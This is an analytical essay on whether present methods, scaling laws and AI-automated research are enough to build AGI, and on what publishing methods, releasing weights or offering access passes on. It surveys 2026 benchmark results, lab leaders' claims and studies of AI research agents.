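# Does Anyone Know How to Build Artificial General Intelligence, and What Should Be Published?

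## What counts as knowing how to build AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, traces the term to a little-noticed 1997 piece on automated arms production by the physicist Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it again around 2002, when a group of AI researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general abilities. Some of the largest AI companies now name AGI as their goal, but researchers disagree about whether the ideas needed to reach it already exist.

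The disagreement matters to anyone deciding whether to publish a result. Suppose a researcher has found a way to let a language model keep learning after its training ends. She can publish the method, show it to a few colleagues or keep it to herself, but she does not know how far anyone is from AGI. If every other part of a working design is already public, her method may complete it. If the field still lacks several other ideas, publishing the method adds one part of the design but does not yet let anyone build AGI. If a large company found the method last year, keeping it secret withholds it only from people outside that company.

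### Sufficiency, knowledge of sufficiency and possession

Here, a "recipe" means any set of ideas and procedures that would produce AGI if carried out with computing power and data that someone could obtain. The question of whether anyone knows how to build AGI is better split into three. The first is sufficiency, or whether existing ideas are enough for a recipe, regardless of what anyone believes. The second is knowledge of sufficiency, or whether anyone has good grounds, before AGI exists, to believe that a given set of ideas is enough. The third is possession, or who holds the ideas, which may be the public, a few laboratories, one group or nobody.

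The human brain shows that AGI is possible, but not whether existing ideas are sufficient to build it. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AGI to resemble the brain, uses the brain as an existence proof that some algorithm can invent sciences and run companies, because people do both. But he also writes of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, that "nobody knows how it works". The brain may rely on principles that no one has thought of yet.

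A method can also be enough to build AGI before anyone has good reason to think so. The transformer, a neural network design from 2017 that most leading models still use, is a smaller-scale example. Its inventors presented it as a better way to translate text, and their readers had little reason to suspect that systems built on it would later write software. Byrnes lists other inventions that could have come years earlier than they did, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He concedes that such delays are rare when the possible profits are extreme.

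In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who doubts that AGI is close, separates the question of whether humanity has the ideas needed to build it from the question of whether anyone knows that those ideas are sufficient. He thinks, "not super strongly", that humanity still lacks some of the ideas. He also reports that, as far as he has found, ideas *knowably* sufficient for AGI are neither widespread nor obvious among the people he talks to. Instead, he meets people who feel that nothing stands in the way any more, and he answers that a bridge does not hold weight merely because nothing prevents it from doing so. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that things that grow often do succeed unless something blocks them, as when breeders improved cattle without understanding genetics. Benson-Tilsen replies that breeders choose among animals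 that evolution had already made very good, while AI developers have no such stock to select from.

His argument bears more on what people can justifiably claim to know than on what they might manage to build. Abram Demski, debating him in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, points out that developers who fail can try again. On this view, a company could reach AGI by repeatedly fixing what failed, and learn that its methods were sufficient only once the system was running. Nobody can yet give good grounds for claiming to know how to build AGI, but this is weak evidence that AGI is far away.

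A company can know more about building AI than its released products show. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI credited the solution to an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it had just released. Astra was therefore the wrong system by which to judge the company's methods. The case is limited evidence, since the proof still awaited independent scrutiny and the internal model may have been stronger only because it used more computing power. Outsiders could not tell whether it also relied on a new idea. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, counts systems that companies use only internally among those that the public and policymakers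 know least about.

A publication can change any one of these without changing the others. A new idea may be the last one needed to build AGI. A convincing demonstration that a familiar method is enough would contain no new method, but people would learn that it works and investors would know where to put their money. A paper describing what one laboratory already does changes only who has the method.

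### What a recipe contains, and what a paper passes on

Papers exist to share the ideas in a recipe, such as a network design, a training objective or a trick that keeps learning stable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data, specialised labour and computing power as the resources needed to carry those ideas out. It puts the cost of acquiring them for a leading system, built from scratch, at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Publishing a paper doesn't provide readers with those chips. A paper can describe a dataset, and its authors can release one, though developers of the most advanced models disclose little about theirs.

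Engineering skill is the awkward case because only some of it can be written down. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts what AI papers leave out into three kinds, following the sociologist Harry Collins. Relational knowledge is what authors omit because they assume readers know the earlier work, such as a component borrowed from a cited paper. Somatic knowledge is the practitioner's feel for the work, such as the ability to see from a training log that something is wrong. Collective knowledge consists of habits that a whole community shares and no individual thinks to write down, such as the standard ways of preparing data.

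Their definition is precise enough to test. The decisions a person must make to reproduce a paper's code are tacit if an AI agent cannot settle them from the paper alone, but can once it also has the code of the works cited, the errors and results from running its own attempt, and the code and results of a wider group of similar papers. Li and colleagues built an agent that uses these resources in turn and tested it on 40 recent papers. On average, its versions came within about 10% of the official code's performance.

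AI systems can now recover a good part of what papers omit, under favourable conditions. The agent could run its attempts and learn from the failures, which an outsider cannot do with a very expensive training run. It also learned community habits from public code, which does not exist for a technique that only one laboratory uses. The definition also excludes any skill that even the full set of resources fails to reveal. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) makes a broader claim, argued rather than measured, that know-how used to pass only through close human contact and that language models can now absorb it and pass it on at scale. If this is even partly right, a paper published today passes on more of a recipe than the same paper would have ten years ago, because the reader's AI system fills in some of the gaps.

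### What the recipe is for

People define AGI differently, and a set of ideas may be enough to build it under one definition but not another. OpenAI defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Benson-Tilsen instead defines AGI by how it comes to affect the world. Humans learned how to figure things out, used those skills to learn a great deal more, and then built powerful things with that knowledge. An AGI in his sense has very large effects by the same route. In the debate with Demski, he adds that one can recognise such a system because it comes up with ideas itself rather than mainly copying them. The ideas need not be new to the world, since reinventing them counts. In his example, a child forms the concept of a chair largely on her own and attaches the word to it later.

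Byrnes proposes testing whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and bring it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human intervention. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets a more ordinary standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with tests of ten equally weighted mental abilities. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model in 2025, scored 57% overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

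A system trained on the records of every office trade might keep the accounts, draft the contracts and write the programs of most firms better than their staff did, without supervision. It would meet OpenAI's definition. If it broke down whenever a task called for a concept that nobody had written about, it would fail Benson-Tilsen's. It would probably fail Byrnes's test too, because a company growing to a billion dollars keeps running into situations without precedent. A different system might match an educated adult on all ten abilities, and so score 100%, but never build a billion-dollar company, since very few educated adults build one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, because they set out to measure human-level AI and leave what they call "economy-level" AI to others.

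The definitions also disagree about actual systems. Huxiu assesses GPT-6 Astra against four definitions, based on economic value, learning efficiency, cognitive profile and acceleration of research, and reaches contradictory verdicts. It also mentions a small AI-managed shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, granted staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The shop was a small version of Byrnes's test, and the AI failed it, though one shop proves little and many human owners lose money in their first months. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examined the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on psychological testing or learning efficiency, and the economic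 definitions could not be applied without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones worked alone in choosing and scoring the definitions, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise shows how verdicts can diverge but not which one is right.

Part of the trouble is that "AGI" can refer to either generality or level of intelligence, which George Musser separates in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He notes that by some older definitions, AGI arrived several years ago. The choice of definition also affects what a researcher should fear from her own result. If she worries about jobs, what matters is whether it helps people build OpenAI's kind of system, but if she worries about a machine that outthinks humanity and acts on it, what matters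 is whether it helps them build Benson-Tilsen's. The same paper may contribute a lot to the former and almost nothing to the latter.

### How developers make a large language model

Most claims that a recipe for AGI already exists are about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, which is made of many layers of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a *weight*. Training a network means repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors, and doing this with a many-layered network is called deep learning. The transformer is a type of neural network that uses attention, a mechanism that lets it pick out the parts of a text that matter most for the word it is processing.

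In the first stage, pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. To do that well, it has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers then train it on human preferences. People judge which of its answers are better, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the LLM is rewarded for answers that the second model rates highly.

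The latest stage is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Training makes it more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers. Finally, developers connect the model to software that lets it use tools, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps, which makes it an *agent*.

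Demski argues that each training stage has a limit. Pretraining can at best match what people can produce in large amounts. Preference training can reach the limit of what people can recognise as good, which is higher because judging a proof is easier than finding one. Training on checkable tasks removes the limit set by human judgement, but directly only where an exact check exists; elsewhere, developers depend on the skill carrying over. These limits come from Demski's reasoning, and nobody has measured them. On his account, whether present methods are sufficient depends on how far ability gained on checkable tasks spreads to work that no program can grade. Present methods also keep changing; by his account, developers changed them substantially twice between 2022 and 2024.

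### Publishing a method, releasing weights, offering access

Each of these ingredients can leave a laboratory in a different way. Publishing a method gives readers the idea, but they still have to find the chips, the data and the skill they lack. That may be no obstacle if the method is cheap, but if it works only at great scale, only a handful of organisations can use it immediately.

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone who downloads them can run the model or train it further without paying for the original training. They can also remove its refusals of harmful requests, a procedure that CBS News' *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* calls "abliteration". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses that once the weights are public, developers cannot revise their training choices and can hardly trace the versions that spread.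 But a developer can release the weights and keep its data and training procedure secret, so recipients get a working model without instructions for making a better one.

A developer that offers access to a model through a website or programming interface keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can monitor how people use the model, change it or switch it off. Others can still copy some of the model's abilities through *distillation*, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Because the student needs a teacher, distillation spreads existing abilities but does not directly advance the frontier.

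OpenAI has had to consider whether to release model weights and whether to publish methods. It once hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, but in *Our principles* its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), calls that worry misplaced. On methods, however, OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

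## Testing the claim that present methods are enough

The claim that present methods are enough for AGI has a strong form and a weaker one. In the strong form, developers will reach AGI by refining present methods and scaling them, which means giving them more computing power, data and parameters (a network's weights). In the weaker form, something may still be missing, but AI systems built with present methods will find it. This requires only that those systems be good at AI research. If the weaker form is true, existing ideas are still enough, because developers can use them to build an AI that does the remaining research.

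### What scaling laws let developers predict

Confidence in scaling began with a regularity in prediction error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of one. Its *loss* is high when it gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as the number of parameters, N, grew. For models with enough data and training, and with K as a constant, the curve is

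L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

Doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, a cut of about 5%. Ten times as many parameters cut the loss by 16%, and halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for data and computing power. A company could therefore train small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger model would predict text before paying to train it.

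The curves describe past experiments and depend on how the experimenters ran them. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that model and data should grow in equal proportion. To check this, they built the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla and trained it on more than four times as much text as DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, using the same computing power. Chinchilla performed better. The gain required no new kind of network, so it is evidence for refining present methods. But for two years developers had relied on a law that fitted its data well and led them to build models too large for the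 computing power they used.

Hoffmann and colleagues also put the amount of data, D, into the formula:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is their estimate of the loss that would remain at any scale, because text is never fully predictable. At Chinchilla's size, the other two terms add about 0.25. Doubling both the parameters and the data lowers the total loss by only about 2%, but it cuts the part that scaling can remove by almost a fifth. Whether that is a small or large improvement depends on how much loss scaling can't remove, and researchers disagree about that amount. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the same experiments in 2024 and estimated it at about 1.82.

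Neither formula has a term for what a model can do. The loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens can be predicted from grammar, common facts and the previous few words. Suppose that predicting one token in ten thousand requires a step of original reasoning. The average would be nearly the same whether a model learned to predict all of those tokens or none. Developers can forecast the average, but they have to build the model to find out which abilities it has.

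OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, illustrates this. In it, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports models' log-perplexity, or average loss per token, on text they did not see in training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%. Over that modest range, Pachocki writes, models went from fluent conversation to productive step-by-step reasoning and then, at about 0.76, to groundbreaking results in mathematics. Nobody could tell in advance that those abilities would appear at those scores. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he does not know what they will be.

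The figures have weaknesses, several of which Pachocki names himself. He measured them on OpenAI's internal code, which is only one kind of text. They leave out reasoning training, which makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) adds that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort the comparison. He also notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz further objects that everything about these models improves over time, so a lower loss may accompany better mathematics without causing it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove a model accurate.

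A better test may now be possible. Microsoft reported that its base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's data, with the same tokens, which is close to the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. If both companies gave their models the same further training and then compared the results, they would learn how well loss predicts ability.

### Arguments for expecting scaling to continue to work

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known historical argument in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power beat methods built on researchers' own understanding of a problem. Chess programs that relied on massive search beat programs based on strong players' knowledge, and the results were similar in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem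 to keep improving with more computation.

Sutton's lesson helps a researcher choose between two ways of working. It does not imply that any current general method will reach AGI, because a method can use computing power well and still reach a limit. It also does not imply that the field has all the ideas it needs. The search that won at chess was not enough for Go, and researchers had to work out how a program could learn to judge positions by playing against itself. Sutton himself doubts that large language models are the right general method.

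Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is unusually high now and will fall when spending on computing power levels off. The computing power behind the largest training runs has grown several-fold each year, much faster than chips improve, because companies also spend more each time. That cannot last, since a few more tenfold increases in spending would take up a noticeable share of the world economy. For now, developers are crossing in a few years a range of computing power that would otherwise take decades. At fourfold growth a year, computing power increases tenfold in about 20 months, compared with almost seven years at 40% growth. The argument assumes that AGI needs some unknown amount of computing power within the range developers are now crossing.

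This is a good argument about timing for anyone who already believes that the range contains such a point. For someone who thinks an idea is missing, more computing power helps mainly by making experiments cheaper, and the extra money pays for more researchers. The same reasoning predicts a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that recent progress on long tasks has been unusually fast because reinforcement learning began as a small part of the computing budget, so developers could multiply it faster than the whole budget grew. The essay forecasts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share.

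Another argument is that developers have repeatedly fixed faults in their methods. Preference training turned base models into useful assistants, and reasoning training then taught them to work through hard questions before answering. On this view, similar repairs will fix the remaining faults, such as weak memory and poor judgement. OpenAI's perplexity figures add some support. As thezvi reads them, pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve markedly again only with GPT-5.3.

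The repairs show that developers can overcome faults without replacing the whole design. But someone who said in 2022 that existing ideas were enough was right only if reasoning training was a refinement rather than a new idea. The strong form of the claim can be proved wrong only if its supporters say beforehand which changes would count as new ideas. Even afterwards, the history may not settle the question. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* compares AGI development to large software projects, some of which depend on a sudden insight while others succeed through long, steady work in which nobody can later find the decisive step.

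### Measured abilities in late 2026

Some abilities that sceptics treated as tests of general intelligence have improved very quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that a system must work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

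The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other companies' models and does not claim that Astra is AGI. The 37-point difference came from using different software around the same model. This favours the strong form of the claim, because ordinary engineering fixed what could have been mistaken for a missing ability. It also makes the higher score harder to interpret, since good note-keeping may matter more in these puzzles than elsewhere.

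METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how models perform on tasks closer to paid work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and had models attempt the same ones. The tasks ranged from single steps that took a few seconds to research problems for which experts had eight hours. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

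Timothy B. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5 managed tasks of about 30 seconds, GPT-4 about 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, about 12 hours. By then the models were solving some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could no longer put a firm upper limit on their ability. Its range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours.

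*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder set of tasks that METR published on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year and reach a full working year around the middle of 2028. The slowdown that was forecast on LessWrong had not yet appeared.

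That extrapolation is weaker evidence about AGI than it seems. It uses a 50% success rate, and a worker who failed half the time would need constant supervision. METR also estimated, rather than measured, how long the longest new tasks take humans. No horizon corresponds to AGI either. When METR first published the trend, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts) objected that readers had wrongly taken it as a forecast of AGI within five years. The trend has since become steeper, but the objection still holds because most of the tasks used to measure the trend have answers a computer can check.

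The new suite also includes work that requires judgement, and models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Demski asks how far ability gained on checkable tasks spreads to work that no program can grade. In November 2026 it had not spread far enough for models to do either of these tasks well.

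The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone and 164 on software, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, now lead the index. But when Epoch gave six models, including those two, real tasks from its own office, none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

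Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that one point on a benchmark may represent a tiny improvement or a huge one, whereas a rise of one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale. Benchmarks can therefore show which of two models is better without showing how much better it is or how far either is from AGI.

Records from inside companies are another check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than popular forecasts implied. A gap is unsurprising, because real work is often connected to other work and its goals change along the way. The size of the gap is less certain,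 partly because staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hold down measured success even while the models improved. Naam also had little data from Anthropic.

Users of the newest models describe a similar unevenness. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reports mostly negative feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems and then fail to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI reported better results. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the company put Astra 5.5 percentage points ahead of Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost, but Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. Both accounts may be accurate, since a test includes instructions that a user may leave unclear.

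### What company leaders claim to know

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote in *Reflections*, a post on his blog, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He gave no argument for this in the post. OpenAI had just announced o3, a reasoning model with strong results in mathematics and programming, and he may have been extrapolating from it. By AGI he presumably meant what OpenAI's charter defines, which concerns economically valuable work and requires less originality than Benson-Tilsen's definition.

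Seven months later, when OpenAI presented GPT-5, Altman told reporters that the model still could not keep learning while in use, an ability he would expect of AGI. The two statements are consistent if he knew of a way to add that ability. He did not describe one, so outsiders cannot check the basis for his confidence.

Others have said that AGI is already here. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, when an AI would be able to start and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang replied, "I think we've achieved AGI", and added that the company would not have to last. This test is much easier than Byrnes's, which requires a billion dollars in yearly revenue, and Huang could not point to an AI that had passed it.

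After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the business publication Expansión ran an article headlined "AGI has arrived", in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed the claim. In November Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, claimed only that GPT-6.2 Astra "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". That is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that the model has general intelligence, since Musser's pocket calculator also surpasses people at arithmetic.

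All of these speakers have an interest in being believed. Nvidia sells the chips that scaling requires, and OpenAI needs investors to pay for them. The term AGI also has commercial consequences for OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki says there is evidence* mentions a reported agreement with Microsoft to measure AGI by a financial return of $100 billion, which doesn't measure whether a system can form new ideas.

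Company leaders' interest in the claim does not make it false, and they have seen models that outsiders have not. They also sometimes speak against their own interest, as when Pachocki acknowledged that his perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. Anthropic has not published similar figures, but this shows little about what they are, because, as thezvi points out, securities law restricted what the company could safely disclose after it sold shares to the public in November 2026.

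A claim from inside a laboratory is most useful when the speaker says what would prove it wrong. "We know how to build AGI" has no deadline and lets the speaker define AGI. Pachocki expects new abilities at a perplexity score of 0.68 to 0.70, which is easier to test because anyone with the figures can see when a model reaches that range. But he does not say which abilities he expects, so almost any impressive result could count as a success.

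### Whether AI systems can find what is missing

The weaker form of the claim needs evidence about research, and the laboratories have begun to publish some. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. The news site Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, able to advance deep learning itself, by March 2028.

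The same month, Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The weaker form of the claim depends on models thinking of ideas, and neither company's measure separates that from carrying them out.

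METR's researchers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, interviewed staff, and published their report on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their main result as a 1.9-fold increase since October 2025 in how fast the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models were rising, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though it called that number very uncertain. The 1.9 estimate included models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's earlier figure of 1.7, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, left out the newest of these.

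METR is more independent than the AI companies, though it still depends on them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but that AI companies give it access to their models. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and according to Infobae it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who co-authored the 2020 scaling paper, said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that details of what is driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR for much of the conclusion.

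The report is also weaker evidence about new ideas than its headline figure implies. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. In informal polls, staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work does not speed up a whole company as much. According to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

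Suppose a missing idea would take researchers ten years to find at the old pace. If AI doubled the speed of every part of their work, they would find it in five. If AI sped up only programming and experiments, and the delay came from not knowing what to try, they would save much less time. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but its researchers changed their minds several times about possible bottlenecks and had little confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the conclusion more weight and extrapolates to fully automated AI research in less than a year, though he calls the extrapolation naive.

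In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested original research more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personalities that language models take on. The other asked how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

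They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents did the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing nearly every technical fault themselves, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human authors. But they tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

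Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Stronger models have since appeared, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them. Still, the agents failed to judge which evidence would settle a question, and in its November tests, METR found a similar weakness in newer models.

One observation by Kirgis and colleagues gives some reason to think the weaker form of the claim could be true. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts found. If models can judge research better than they can produce it, developers could use those judgements as a reward to train models to produce better research. But Kirgis and colleagues warn that, because both papers were bad, they cannot tell whether the reviewer recognised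 bad work or would have rejected anything.

The weaker form may also need little originality. Kirgis and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much on steady improvement towards a measurable goal. Pretraining has such a goal, which is to lower the loss. An agent can propose a change, train a small model and see at once whether the loss fell. Pachocki points out that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and he thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027. But he attributes only a smaller part of OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 to automation.

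METR tested how agents do with a goal this clear by trying them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that human contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2, and that a further 1% cost them roughly $2,500 in labour. Starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run, Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while two older models made no real gain. The contest's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but that many of them were unoriginal. People had already improved the starting program dozens of times, so the agents' small gains don't count heavily against them.

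Agents of this kind could reach AGI by trial and error if it needs only a much lower loss. But if it needs something that no one yet knows how to score, such as a way for a model to form lasting concepts from its own experience, the agents must first work out what to measure. Kirgis's agents struggled with an easier version of that task.

### What would amount to knowledge of sufficiency

In Benson-Tilsen's bridge example, an engineer who knows that the bridge will hold can calculate the load it will bear before anyone drives across. Similarly, a developer who knew that present methods were enough could write down, before training a model, which tasks it would manage and which it would fail, including work that no program can grade and continued learning after training. The forecasts would have to be right for several models in a row and come from a method that other people could inspect.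 The same method would then have to predict AGI, under a stated definition, at an amount of computing power that someone could obtain. Developers can already forecast a model's loss before training it. Pachocki's figures give them a chance to try forecasting abilities before their models reach 0.70.

Testing the weaker form requires evidence that agents can make discoveries. Researchers could train a model only on material from before an important idea, such as attention, and see whether agents built on it find that idea or an equally good one without hints. The result would be hard to interpret, because a model trained on less text might fail simply because it was weaker, and agents that rediscovered an old idea might still fail to find a new one. Researchers could avoid the first problem by giving the newest models questions from unpublished papers, whose answers the models haven't seen.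 The weaker form would have serious support if experts accepted most of the agents' results across dozens of such papers, with every failure reported. A single accepted paper would show little, since a developer can submit many and mention only the success.

A laboratory may already have evidence of either kind and be keeping it private. It could let an evaluator such as METR record its forecasts in advance and later report how many came true. Outsiders could then judge the evidence without the laboratory publishing its methods.

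## Testing whether transformers and deep learning are necessary or a dead end

Present methods depend on the transformer, which is one design for a neural network, and on deep learning, which is the way developers train it. The two could fail separately. If transformers reach a limit, developers might swap in another network and train it much as before, but if deep learning does, they would have to give up most of what the field has built since about 2010.

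### Four claims about a component

People arguing about transformers often conflate four claims. A component is *necessary* for AGI if every recipe that anyone could carry out includes it. It is *sufficient* if developers can reach AGI by combining it with what they already have. It is *useful but replaceable* if it helps, but something else could feasibly do the same job. It is a *dead end* if no amount of work on systems built around it leads to AGI, so developers would have to remove it.

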